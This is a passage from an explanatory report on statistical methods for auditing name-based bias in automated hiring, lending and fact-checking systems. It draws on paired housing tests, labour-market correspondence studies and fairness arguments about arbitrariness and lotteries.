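p = 2 × P(X ≥ b), where X is the number of heads in n fair tosses,

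with a maximum of 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs flip. If 60 favour name A and 40 favour name B, the p-value is 0.057, just short of the usual 5 percent threshold. A split of 61 to 39 would pass it. If the flips divide 50 to 50, the p-value is 1.

| Flips favouring A | Flips favouring B | Net difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 0.057 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 points | 0.000002 |
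| 210 | 190 | 2 points | 0.34 |

The last three rows have the same net difference, but the evidence for it is much stronger in some than in others. Random flips go in each direction equally often, so they don't bias the net difference, but they make it harder to detect. An audit can therefore miss a directional bias in an unstable system that it would easily find in a stable one.

A p-value of 1 doesn't prove equal treatment. With 50 flips each way in 1,000 pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the net difference runs from about −2 to 2 percentage points. The test also can't distinguish chance flips from effects in opposite directions, since both produce an even split.

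McNemar's test requires one independent pair per case. An auditor who runs each case several times should first average the runs, because otherwise one unusual case counts many times. In their fact-checking experiment, Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran each statement five times and combined the runs. They then used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones or the reverse.

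Five of the six models showed a statistically significant directional bias between the male and female versions, though not all in the same direction. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B judged statements false more often when the speaker was a man, by 2.3 percentage points each, and Llama-3.2 3B did so by 2.2 points. Phi-4 14B and Qwen-3 14B judged them false more often when the speaker was a woman, by 0.8 and 0.7 points. Differences this small are significant because the models judged more than 8,000 statements.

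GPT-4.1 Mini's flips did not significantly favor one direction in any comparison, including those with a gender-neutral job title, but chance alone can't explain them. If the job title had no effect on any statement, each of the three versions would be the odd one out equally often. The neutral version was the odd one out for 7.4 percent of statements, compared with 3.0 percent for the male version and 3.5 percent for the female one. Changing the title from neutral to gendered must therefore have affected some of the model's answers, in ways that largely cancelled out.

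Chalehchaleh and colleagues suggest that explicit gender terms may trigger the model's safety training and make its answers more consistent. The wording may also be a cause, since "Male Judge" is an odd way to describe a judge. Neither explanation implies that the model treats men and women differently. One would have to compare the five runs within each version to find out how much of the 6.5 percent flip rate between those two versions is due to chance.

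### Testing direction with several groups

With six groups there are 15 possible pairs, and testing each pair separately invites false alarms. *AgentFairBench* uses a permutation test that covers all the groups at once:

1. Average the runs for each version of each case.
2. Compute the mean score of each group across all cases, and take the highest mean minus the lowest.
3. Shuffle the group labels among the versions of each case, separately for every case, and compute the same difference again.
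4. Repeat the shuffle B times, for example 10,000, and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens m times, the p-value is (1 + m) / (1 + B).

If the names have no effect, the labels are interchangeable within a case, and the real difference should look like the shuffled ones. The test does not assume normally distributed noise. Shuffling labels across the whole data set instead of within cases would mix strong applications with weak ones and lose the benefit of matching.

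A permutation test that shuffles group labels within each case can't test the average within-case spread (the highest score minus the lowest). Shuffling leaves the scores in each case unchanged, so the spread stays the same and the p-value is always 1. The difference between group means does change, but it detects only an ordering of the groups that recurs from case to case, because opposite effects cancel out in the average.

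*AgentFairBench* applied both measures to 7,909 decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage. The decisions came from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each application appeared under six types of name. Some instructions called for a direct decision, some called for step-by-step reasoning or a simulated panel discussion, and some allowed the model to respond with a request for more information.

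The table shows the ratio of the spread across names to the spread expected from noise, where 1 means no excess. It also gives the permutation test's p-value, corrected for 34 tests.

| Model, field and instructions | Spread relative to noise | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, hiring, reasoning | 1.89 | 0.667 |
| Llama, lending, information request | 2.40 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet, hiring, direct | 0.97 | 0.003 |
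| Llama, hiring, direct | 0.79 | 0.005 |
| Fable, hiring, panel | 0.99 | 0.011 |
| Sonnet, hiring, panel | 0.90 | 0.042 |

The spread clearly exceeded a usable noise estimate in only two combinations, and the groups had a significant ordering in only four others. A small but consistent difference between groups adds very little to the spread within each case, and a wide spread can occur without any consistent order among the groups.

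Opposite effects could explain the two wide spreads, which *AgentFairBench* too quickly interprets as scatter rather than disparity. Such effects would also produce more variation across names than noise explains, without a group that regularly gains. The data can't show which explanation is right. Llama's noise varied greatly between applications in these two combinations, so the estimates are fragile, and the confidence interval for lending runs from 1.22 to 13.83.

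In all four significant combinations, White men's names had the lowest mean score, by 1.44 to 2.67 points out of 100. In one of them, Sonnet made direct hiring decisions and selected 50 percent of White men and 64.6 percent of Black women. The resulting impact ratio of 0.77 was the only one of the 34 below the four-fifths threshold.

The permutation test shows that the groups differ but not which one scores lowest, so the direction of the difference is less certain than the p-values suggest. Haiku's hiring scores with step-by-step reasoning had the widest gap between group means in the study, 4.54 points. Black men had the lowest mean in that case, but the result fell just short of significance.

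As a check, *AgentFairBench* split the hiring applications into the original 12 and 12 added later. With all the models combined, White men came last in both halves, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.028. This is the chance (1/6 × 1/6) that a group named in advance would come last twice. If White men were singled out because they came last in the first half, the chance that they would also come last in the second is one in six, which is weak evidence. There were also only five names per group, so a few unusual names could explain the result.

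### Gross and net discrimination in housing

Researchers who test human decision-makers have argued for decades about how to treat effects in opposite directions. In a paired housing test, a White tester and a minority tester with equivalent finances approach the same agent about the same home. Gross discrimination is the share of tests in which the agent favours the White tester. Net discrimination is that share minus the share in which the agent favours the minority tester, so it corresponds to the net difference. The flip rate adds the two shares, so it is larger than either measure.

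The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has sponsored four national studies of this kind. HUD's *Paired Testing and the Housing Discrimination Studies* (2014) describes the most recent of them, from 2012, which covered 8,047 paired tests in 28 metropolitan areas. Pitingolo and Ross (2015), in *Housing Discrimination Among Available Housing Units in 2012*, report how often one tester heard about more homes than the other:

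| Tests | White tester favoured (gross) | Minority tester favoured | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals, White and Black testers | 27.5% | 18.5% | 9.0 points |
| Sales, White and Black testers | 46.1% | 32.6% | 13.5 points |
| Sales, White and Hispanic testers | 39.9% | 37.7% | 2.3 points |

The net figure in the last row is not statistically significant, although agents treated the two testers alike in only 22 percent of those tests.

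The researchers who ran the 2012 study put more weight on the net figures because, as HUD quotes them, "gross measures reflect a lot of random differences in treatment". For instance, an agent may have rented out a flat between the two visits. If the order of the visits is random, such chance differences should favour each tester equally often, so subtraction removes them.

This reasoning assumes that every test favouring the minority tester is an accident. The National Academies' *Defining Housing Discrimination* notes that the net measure understates discrimination if some of those tests reflect real differences in treatment. Suppose an agent steers White buyers away from one neighbourhood and Black buyers away from another. Both practices depend on race, but they cancel out in the net measure.

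In a 2002 pilot study at two sites, researchers sent three testers to the same agent to measure the random part directly. Two of the three were of the same race, so differences in how the agent treated those two gave a rough baseline for random variation. According to Pitingolo and Ross, the pilot found no evidence that the net measure understated discrimination. They add that steering in the 2012 sales tests, at 5 to 6 percentage points net for Black and Asian testers, was far too rare to explain the gaps of 30 to 40 points between the gross and net figures.

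The case for the net measure is reasonable but not conclusive. A small pilot would probably miss moderate effects, since for a yes-or-no outcome, a 20-point effect in every case raises the flip rate only four points above the rate expected from chance alone. The net figure is the right one for judging whether minority home seekers lose out overall. But neither it nor the gross figure, which includes chance differences in treatment, can show how often race affects what an agent does.

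### Estimating the effects in individual cases

An auditor who can run each case several times under each name can directly detect effects that cancel. For each case, let r_A and r_B be the shares of runs in which the system selects it, out of R runs under name A and R under name B. The difference r_A − r_B estimates the name's effect on that case. Averaging these differences over all cases would let opposite effects cancel, so the auditor squares them first.

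The squared difference is too large on average, because random variation also pushes the two rates apart. The correction is to subtract an estimate of that variation for each name:

squared effect = (r_A − r_B)² − r_A(1 − r_A)/(R − 1) − r_B(1 − r_B)/(R − 1).

Correcting for chance requires at least two runs per name. Suppose the system selects a résumé in seven of ten runs under name A and four of ten under name B. The squared difference in selection rates is 0.3² = 0.09. The corrections for chance are 0.21/9 for A and 0.24/9 for B, which add up to 0.05. Subtracting them from 0.09 gives an estimate of 0.04 for the true squared difference.

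The estimate for a single case is very noisy and can be negative. If the system selects a résumé in five of ten runs under each name, the estimate is −0.056. The auditor should keep negative estimates when averaging over cases, because replacing them with zero would make a system that ignores names appear to react to them.

Now suppose that half of the cases in a population gain 20 points under name B (from 40 to 60 percent) and half lose 20 (from 60 to 40 percent). The mean effect is zero, but the mean squared effect is 0.2² = 0.04. With ten runs per name for each case, the uncorrected squared differences would average 0.088, of which 0.048 is noise. The correction removes that noise on average and leaves 0.04, whose square root is the typical effect size, 20 percentage points. With 100 cases, or 2,000 runs in total, the standard error of the mean squared effect is about 0.011, so an auditor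 would very probably detect effects of this size.

The same calculation separates one-directional from opposite effects, because

mean squared effect = (mean effect)² + variance of the effects.

| Population | Mean squared effect | Squared mean effect | Variance of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases gain 20 points | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Three quarters gain 20, one quarter lose 20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
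| Half gain 20, half lose 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Chance alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor can test whether the mean squared effect could be zero by shuffling again, this time moving each case's 2R results randomly between the two names. If the name has no effect on any case (the sharp null), these results are interchangeable. Opposite effects do not cancel in this test.

A significant result may only mean that the system is sensitive to names in general, so the auditor should repeat the calculation for a placebo swap.

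None of this works with a single run per version, which is one reason the résumé experiment by Nghiem and colleagues could not separate the effect of names from noise in the judges' scores.

### Employers that favour men and employers that favour women

Economists have used the same correction to study hiring by people. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. They sent up to eight applications for each job, for up to 125 jobs per company, and randomly varied the names to suggest race and sex. Employers contacted about 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days.

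Names that suggested a Black applicant lowered the contact rate by 2.1 percentage points. The average gap by sex was 0.02 points, with a standard error of 0.3, so an audit of the whole market would have found no sex discrimination.

But the gender gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points around an average of almost zero. Kline and colleagues found evidence that some companies discriminated against men, and weaker evidence that some discriminated against women (p = 0.05). Clothing shops tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods men.

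Estimated gaps would vary between companies by chance even if the true gaps were all equal. To remove this chance variation, the researchers subtracted the squared standard error of each company's estimate. They show that this is equivalent to multiplying the gaps at different jobs in the same company and averaging the products. Chance errors at different jobs are unrelated, so they tend to average out, leaving only the tendency that the jobs share.

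They also compared gaps from different waves of the experiment, which ran from 2019 to 2021, and got a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The companies' preferences were therefore fairly stable over time. A software auditor can do a similar check by running all the cases in two separate batches and multiplying each case's difference in one batch by its difference in the other.

Effects of similar size can look very different in an average, as the results for race and sex show. The typical company-level effect, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared mean gap and the variance between companies, is about 2.8 percentage points for race and about 2.7 for sex. The results for race are consistent with every company either favouring White applicants or treating both groups equally, while the effects for sex went both ways and cancelled out.

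Identifying which companies discriminated was much harder than showing that some did. When the researchers limited the expected share of false accusations to 5 percent, they could identify 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, one as discriminating against men and none as discriminating against women.

A company's average can hide opposite effects at its individual jobs, just as a market average can hide them between companies. Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, therefore looked at single jobs. They treat each job as having one probability of calling back a man, p, and another of calling back a woman, q. Suppose a job receives two applications from men and two from women. Averaged over all jobs,

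- the chance that the job calls back both men is the mean of p²,
- the chance that it calls back both women is the mean of q²,
- the chance that it calls back a particular man and a particular woman is the mean of pq.

Adding the means of p² and q² and subtracting twice the mean of pq gives the mean of (p − q)², the mean squared effect. Two applications per group are enough, because the second shows how consistently the employer treats that group.

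Kline and Walters applied the method to an earlier experiment in Mexico City, in which 802 jobs received eight applications each. Women had an average advantage of 2.5 percentage points, but the standard deviation of that advantage across jobs was 17.9 points. At least 9 percent of the jobs had discrimination against women, and at least 19 percent had discrimination against men.

The method assumes that one application does not affect the response to another. Kline and Walters found no sign of such effects in the data, but they suspect the assumption would fail if a job received many more applications, which limits how much anyone can learn about a single employer. Using data from a US experiment on race, they estimate that sending ten applications per job would identify only 7 to 10 percent of the jobs where the employer discriminates, if the rate of false accusations stayed below 0.2 percent.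 Someone auditing software can run a suspicious case hundreds of times and get a far more precise answer.

### Splitting unfairness into components

In *Prejudice and Volatility*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to build the distinction between consistent bias and instability into a single measure for language models. To measure how strongly models associate occupations with men or women, they put each occupation into many sentences from Wikipedia and recorded the probability p that the model assigned to male rather than female words.

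For two genders, the discrimination risk in one sentence is |2p − 1|, where p is the probability of one gender. It is 0 when both genders are equally likely and 1 when either is certain. The total risk is the average of this value over all sentences. Prejudice risk is the same formula applied to the average of p, and volatility risk is the total risk minus the prejudice risk.

If p is 0.7 in half of the sentences and 0.3 in the other half, the total risk is 0.4. The average of p is 0.5, so prejudice is zero and volatility is 0.4. If p is 0.7 in every sentence, the total risk is still 0.4, but all of it is prejudice.

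Liu and colleagues tested 12 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to LLaMA2, and found that prejudice made up most of the risk in all of them. Volatility was highest for ALBERT, at 23 percent of the total. These models are all long out of date. The definition of volatility also keeps it low, because variation counts only when the stereotype changes direction. If p is 0.8 in half of the sentences and 0.6 in the rest, volatility is zero, because the model leans towards men every time. Volatility also measures differences between sentences, not between repeated runs of the same sentence.

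*Malice, inequality, instability, or ignorance?* (Yang, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Illinois, divides unfairness into four parts: systematic error overall, differences between groups, differences between contexts, and randomness. It uses the law of total variance, under which the variance of a result equals the variance between group means plus the average variance within groups. Applying the law again splits the variance within groups into a part between contexts and a part between runs.

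This separates randomness from everything else, which the 2024 framework does not do. But to find opposite effects, an auditor has to follow the same cases across groups. For example, in a population where names don't matter, half of the résumés might have a 40 percent chance under both names and half a 60 percent chance. The population whose effects cancel has the same mix of chances under each name, so a split that looks at each name separately gives identical results for the two populations.

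Matching the résumés across names adds a component for the interaction between résumé and name, which is the extent to which the name's effect differs from one résumé to another:

| Source of variance | Effects cancel | Names don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 0 | 0 |
| Résumé | 0 | 0.01 |
| Interaction of résumé and name | 0.01 | 0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The interaction is 0.01 rather than 0.04 because the two chances are 20 points apart, but each is only 10 points from the résumé's own average. Even when a name changes everyone's chances by 20 points, the interaction is only 4 percent of the total variance. Reporting the interaction as a share of the total makes a large effect look negligible, so it is better to report the typical effect in percentage points.

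## How the cutoff turns small score changes into changed decisions

Many systems give each applicant a score and select everyone who reaches a cutoff. If changing an applicant's name changes the score, the decision changes only when the cutoff lies between the two scores. With a cutoff of 6, the decision flips for an applicant who scores 5.9 under name A and 6.1 under name B, but not for one who scores 7 and 9.5. The share of decisions that flip depends on how many applicants score close to the cutoff and how much the name changes their scores.

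### Counting the scores near the cutoff

Let D be an applicant's score under name A minus the score under name B. Take the applicants who score d points higher under name A. The decision flips for those whose score under name B is below the cutoff c by d points or less. If f(c) is the density of scores at the cutoff (the share of applicants per point of score), their share is about f(c) × d. The same reasoning applies to applicants who score higher under name B, so averaging over everyone gives

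flip rate ≈ f(c) × mean of |D|.

The selection gap counts flips in favour of name B as negative, so it uses the signed shift:

selection gap ≈ f(c) × mean of D.

Shifts in opposite directions cancel in the second formula but not in the first. Both formulas assume that the shifts are small compared with the spread of scores and that applicants near the cutoff have typical shifts. If the name matters mostly for borderline applicants, the mean should be taken over only those applicants.

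Suppose base scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. For half of the applicants, name A adds 0.25 points and name B subtracts 0.25. For the other half, the effects reverse. Every applicant's score then differs by half a point between the two names, but the average difference is zero. At a cutoff of 6, the density is 0.266, so the formula gives a flip rate of 0.266 × 0.5, or 13.3 percent. The exact figure is 13.2 percent.

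| Cutoff | Selected under each name | Flip rate | Flips among those selected under at least one name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 4.5 | 83.8% | 8.1% | 9% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 13.2% | 23% |
| 7.5 | 16.2% | 8.1% | 40% |
| 9 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 55% |

The impact ratio is 1.0 in every row. At a cutoff of 9, the flip rate is only 1.8 percent, but more than half of the 3.3 percent of applicants who succeed under at least one name would fail under the other. A selective employer should therefore report the last column too. At a cutoff of 3, of the few applicants rejected under at least one name, 55 percent would succeed under the other.

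### A wider spread under one name

Now suppose name A leaves the base score unchanged, while name B raises or lowers it by 0.5 points with equal probability. The mean score is still 6 under both names. At a cutoff of 6, the system selects half the applicants under either name, and the impact ratio is 1.0. At a cutoff of 9, it selects 2.3 percent under name A and 2.9 percent under name B. The impact ratio is then 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold.

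The gap appears because more applicants score just below 9 than just above it. Raising scores by half a point brings 2.5 percent of applicants up to the cutoff, while lowering them by half a point takes only 1.3 percent below it. The earlier formula misses this because it treats the density as flat around the cutoff. When the mean shift is zero, the advantage of the name with the wider spread is approximately

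−½ × f′(c) × mean of D²,

where f′(c) is the slope of the density at the cutoff. At 9 this gives 0.6 percentage points, which matches the exact gap. At 6 the slope is zero and so is the gap. Below 6 the density is rising, and name B is at a disadvantage.

The standard deviation is about 5 percent larger under name B than under name A, so even a small difference in spread can matter at a high cutoff.

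### The same problem in paired hiring tests

The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection in 1993 to experiments in which matched Black and White testers apply for the same job. Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, sets out the argument with a simple hiring rule. An employer hires an applicant if

X₁ + X₂ ≥ c,

where X₁ stands for the qualifications that the researchers have made identical, and X₂ for everything else that affects the applicant's productivity. Even if X₂ has the same mean in both groups and the employer applies the same cutoff to everyone, the hiring rates can differ because X₂ varies more in one group. Heckman illustrates this with variances of 2.25 and 1. With a cutoff of 0, the hiring rates are:

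| Level of the matched qualifications (X₁) | Less variable group | More variable group |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.3% | 9.1% |
| −1 | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 74.8% |

A weak application succeeds only if X₂ is very high, and a strong one fails only if X₂ is very low. Both extremes are more common in the more variable group, so its weak applications succeed more often and its strong ones fail more often. The same employer can therefore appear to discriminate against either group, depending on how strong the researchers made the applications. Heckman notes that studies rarely report how strong they were.

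Unequal variance can also hide real discrimination. Suppose the employer holds the more variable group to a cutoff of 0.25 and the other group to 0. If the researchers set X₁ below −0.5, the group held to the higher standard still gets more job offers.

Heckman applied the critique to paired tests in three US cities:

| City | Both got the job | Neither did | Only the White tester | Only the Black tester | Different outcomes, among tests with any offer |
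|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 22 | 147 | 19 | 9 | 56% |
| Washington | 40 | 141 | 46 | 14 | 60% |
| Denver | 23 | 103 | 7 | 12 | 45% |

He emphasises that in Chicago and Denver both testers got the same result about 86 percent of the time, and sees only a slight preference for White applicants. But in most of those tests neither tester got the job. When at least one did, the outcomes differed about half the time. In Washington, the net difference was 13 percentage points, which is more than slight. The last column doesn't measure the effect of race, however, because some differences are due to chance and an employer with a single vacancy can't hire both testers.

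Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, proposed a correction for experiments that include both strong and weak applications. It relies on the fact that qualifications make less difference to an applicant's chances when the unobserved part varies more. The model is

chance of a callback, White applicant = Φ(βX − c),

chance of a callback, Black applicant = Φ((βX + γ − c) / s),

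where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, X is the quality of the application and γ is the employer's bonus or penalty for Black applicants. The ratio s compares the standard deviation of the unobserved part for Black applicants with that for White applicants. The effect of quality is β for White applicants and β/s for Black applicants, so dividing one by the other gives s, and the researcher can then solve for γ. If all the applications are equally strong, there is only one callback rate per group, and no way to tell γ from s.

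The correction assumes normal distributions and employers who value the same qualifications equally in both groups. The second assumption is partly testable, because if it holds, every qualification should give the same ratio.

Neumark applied the method to 4,784 applications from an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan. Better résumés raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for Black-sounding ones. Before the correction, the penalty for a Black-sounding name was 3.0 percentage points. After it, the penalty from γ alone was 5.4 to 8.6 points, depending on the specification, but greater variance offset much of it. The estimates of s ranged from 1.15 to 1.37, but none differed significantly from 1, so the data do not establish that the experiment needed correcting.

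Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, extended the analysis to ten experiments. The findings of discrimination held up in the four housing studies, but in the six labour market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. The correction makes the estimates much less precise, so a loss of significance is weak evidence against discrimination. In Neumark's own reanalysis, it made the standard error of the penalty about six times as large.

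Neumark regards the variance effect as an artefact of testing a narrow range of applicants, not as discrimination in the usual legal sense. But real applicants in that range still have different chances depending on their group. A software auditor can see the score under each name, so the statistical model is unnecessary. The test cases still need to cover the real range of quality, and the auditor should report where the cutoff falls within it.

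### Sweeping the cutoff

An audit at one cutoff can miss a problem at another. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and for tools that produce scores, the audit compares groups by their scoring rate. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines this rate as the share of a group that scores above the sample's median. In the example where name B has the wider spread, the median is 6 and the scoring rates are equal. An employer who uses a cutoff of 9 would pass that test with an impact ratio of 1.0, although the ratio for the actual selections is 0.79.

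A cutoff sweep avoids this:

1. Run the matched cases and save the scores as well as the decisions.
2. For each possible cutoff, calculate the selection rate under each name, the flip rate, the net difference and the instability floor.
3. Plot the flip rate and the net difference on the same chart, and mark the cutoff in use.
4. At that cutoff, report the flips as a share of the cases selected under at least one name.

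An auditor can test many cutoffs on the same scores without running the model again. The auditor should choose the range of cutoffs in advance, because the worst result among many cutoffs will often look bad by chance.

With whole-number scores, the flip rates at all the cutoffs add up to the mean absolute shift. An applicant who scores 5 under one name and 7 under the other flips only at cutoffs 6 and 7, so a two-point shift produces two flips. Likewise, the net differences add up to the mean signed shift. These sums are a useful check on the calculations. They also show that changing the cutoff affects how many decisions flip but leaves the scores just as unstable. In the résumé experiment by Nghiem and colleagues, the flip rates for closing assessments were highest at cutoffs between about 4 and 8.

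### Shortlists

Many employers decide how many people to interview rather than what score to require. If an employer interviews the top 24 of 1,000 applicants, the cutoff is the 24th-highest score, so it depends on who applies. For the scores in the first example, the cutoff would be close to 9. At that cutoff, more than half of the people who would make the shortlist under at least one of the two names would make it under only one.

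To test a shortlist, the auditor should change one applicant's name at a time, keep the rest of the pool the same and check whether that applicant moves on or off the list. Changing everyone's name from A to B at once can hide a bias against name B. If name B lowers every score by half a point, the ranking doesn't change and the same 24 people get interviews. In a real pool with both names, applicants with name B would lose places to applicants with name A.

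Each flip on a shortlist also affects another applicant, because someone who drops out makes room for a person whose own name has not changed. The auditor should repeat the test with different applicant pools, since the strength of the other applicants determines who is close to the last place on the shortlist. Whole-number scores often produce ties for that place, so the audit must also use the employer's own tie-breaking rule.

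### When nearly everyone gets the same decision

A system is saturated if it selects or rejects nearly every case. Few scores then lie near the cutoff, so both the flip rate and the selection gap are close to zero regardless of how the name affects the scores. In the first example, a cutoff of 1 would select 99.95 percent of applicants. An audit of 1,000 applicants would more likely than not find no flips, even though the name changes every score by half a point.

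*AgentFairBench* recorded scores alongside decisions. It tested Llama 3.1 8B with 15 combinations of field and instructions. In nine of them, no decision flipped between White men's names and any other group's, and the impact ratio was 1.00. The scores still differed between names in all nine, though the differences were tiny, at most a quarter of a point on average, and some may be noise. But someone who saw only the decisions could not have told whether the names had a small effect or a large one.

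Auditors can find differences that the decisions hide by comparing scores directly. If a system only answers yes or no, they can use the model's probability of "yes", if the software makes it available. They can also test cases closer to the cutoff. When a system gives almost every test case the same answer, finding no changed decisions is valid only for the current cutoff. An employer with twice as many applicants next year may raise the cutoff to a level where the name changes some decisions.

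### Predicting which decisions flip

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way for an employer with thousands of decisions to review to find the ones that depended on a protected trait. The software scores each applicant twice, once as they are and once with the protected traits set to a "privileged" baseline. If the cutoff lies between the two scores, the decision would change, and the software flags it as a flip.

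Barach tested the method on logistic regressions he trained himself, whose inputs included the protected traits. In the main test, the model used census records from the Adult data set to predict who earns more than $50,000, and a positive prediction stood in for advancing a job applicant. He compared several measures by how well they identified the flips. The detection score is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen decision that did not flip, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

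| Measure | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Size of the score shift | 0.963 |
| Closeness to the cutoff | 0.883 |
| Membership of a disadvantaged group | 0.672 |
| Protected traits' share of all influences on the score | 0.265 |

The ratio measure in the last row does worse than guessing. Barach attributes this to its ignoring the distance to the cutoff. Protected traits may account for most of a very weak applicant's score without bringing that applicant near the cutoff. The model advanced only 12.8 percent of people, so applicants near the cutoff, where decisions flip, probably had strong qualifications. Protected traits would then account for only a small share of their scores.

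Much of the advantage of shift size comes from how Barach defined a flip. A decision flips when its score shifts far enough toward the cutoff to reach it. A measure that combined the shift's size and direction with closeness to the cutoff would score exactly 1, because it would restate that definition. Closeness alone scores 0.883 without any rescoring, so the difference between 0.883 and 0.963 is the fairer estimate of what the shift adds.

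The method scored a perfect 1.000 on the COMPAS records of criminal defendants, where race was the only protected trait. Barach attributes this to the single trait, and the shape of the logistic curve explains why. Suppose that race changes the log-odds by 0.5 for everyone in the disadvantaged group. This shifts a score near 50 out of 100 by about 12 points, but a score near 90 by only about 4.5. If the cutoff is 50, the people whose decisions flip have the largest shifts. If the cutoff is 90, they would have much smaller shifts than many people whose decisions don't change, so ranking by shift size would place them low and would not reliably identify the flips.

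An auditor who has both scores doesn't need to predict which decisions flip. On the Adult data, 0.9 percent of people were rejected but would have advanced under the baseline. Barach reports that reviewing the 5 percent of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55 percent of these cases, compared with 6 percent when reviewing by group membership. Listing the rejected applicants whose baseline score reaches the cutoff would find all of them and require reviewing only 0.9 percent of decisions.

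The baseline also needs checking. In total, 8.0 percent of the Adult decisions flipped, affecting 58 percent of the people selected under at least one version. Most people whose decisions flipped had advanced and would have been rejected under the baseline. In a logistic regression, that can't happen if the baseline uses the highest-scoring value of every trait, so at least one value must have been less favourable than intended.

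A ranking would be more useful if it predicted flips the auditor had not already measured. To test this, an auditor could rank the cases using one set of names, then check whether the ranking predicts flips under a new set.

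## Judging whether instability without a disfavoured group is unfair

An audit can show that names change individual decisions while no group loses out overall, but it can't show whether that is unfair. One view is that the system wrongs every applicant whose result depends on their name, whichever group gains on average. Another is that arbitrary decisions matter mainly when they shut the same people out of many jobs. Some people would call the instability a quality problem rather than discrimination, since a lottery between equally good candidates can be fair.

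### An applicant who fails because of a name

In the opening example of 1,000 résumés, 100 succeed only under name A and 100 only under name B. Suppose a woman with name B submits one of the résumés that succeed only under name A. The system rejects her but would have selected her under name A. The 100 résumés that succeed only under name B belong to other people, so their success doesn't help her. Counterfactual fairness is based on a similar concern for the individual, although it is a stricter standard than a name swap can test.

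A decision can be unfair to an applicant because of her name even if that name helps as often as it hurts. People with the name have the same prospects as everyone else only before anyone knows what is in their résumés. A real applicant has a particular work history, and given that history, the name can decide whether she succeeds. An employer who turned women away from engineering jobs could not defend itself by turning away as many men from nursing jobs.

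A more serious objection applies when a placebo swap flips as many decisions as a demographic swap, because the system may then be reacting to the name as text rather than to the race or sex it suggests. The applicant can still complain that an irrelevant detail decided her case, but that complaint is weaker, and people with any name could make it.

When a system's decisions are partly random, an applicant's name can affect her chance of getting the job. If it lowers that chance from 60 to 40 percent, she can object to losing those 20 percentage points even if she gets the job.

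### Exclusion by one employer and by many

Nghiem and colleagues call symmetric instability a form of algorithmic arbitrariness. They cite a 2022 argument by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman.

Creel and Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision does not generally wrong the person it affects. They call a decision arbitrary if the selection method serves the employer's aims less well than it could. An employer who selects badly may harm its own business, but it has no general duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. There are exceptions, for example if the employer has promised to use certain criteria. Refusing someone because of race is also wrong, but Creel and Hellman say this is because race is a bad reason, not because the decision is arbitrary.

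Creel and Hellman are concerned about scale. If many employers use the same software, or different software trained on the same data, a person whom it misjudges may be unable to find work anywhere in the sector. Exclusion from so many opportunities does serious harm, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary criterion can't justify it, and even a sensible one may not. They therefore want to make decisions less uniform, for instance by choosing at random among several models of similar accuracy for each decision.

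Uniform decisions can leave far more applicants without any interview than independent ones. Suppose ten employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use the same ranking, 75 percent of the applicants get no interview, compared with about 6 percent (0.75¹⁰) if their decisions are independent.

Nghiem and colleagues are right that this kind of harm doesn't depend on a gap between groups, as Creel and Hellman also say. But they go further, writing that systematic arbitrary variation linked to a protected trait undermines "procedural legitimacy", whichever group it favours. Creel and Hellman make no such claim about a single employer. The résumé experiment also simulated only one hiring process at a time, so it couldn't show that the same applicant would fail with many employers. Nghiem and colleagues point out that even a modest flip rate could produce many arbitrary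 outcomes in a large organisation, but many people would then lose one opportunity each, which is different from the repeated rejection of one person that worries Creel and Hellman.

The experiment also gives some reason to expect repeated exclusion to be less common. In most of the sets where changing the name changed the wording a lot, a second run under the same name also changed it a lot. An applicant who fails because of variation between runs may succeed on the next attempt.

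An auditor could test directly for repeated exclusion by running the same matched résumés through several employers' systems. The auditor would then report the share of résumés that every system rejects under one name but at least one accepts under the other. A high share would be a serious problem even if every employer had an impact ratio of 1.0.

### The case for lotteries

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) argues for some randomness in selection. It builds on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, a fairness-based reason for a person to receive something. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of survival with it are 51 and 49 percent. If the hospital always chooses the patient with the higher figure, the other has no chance of getting it, despite having almost as strong a claim.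 A weighted lottery gives everyone with a claim some chance, and people with stronger claims a better chance.

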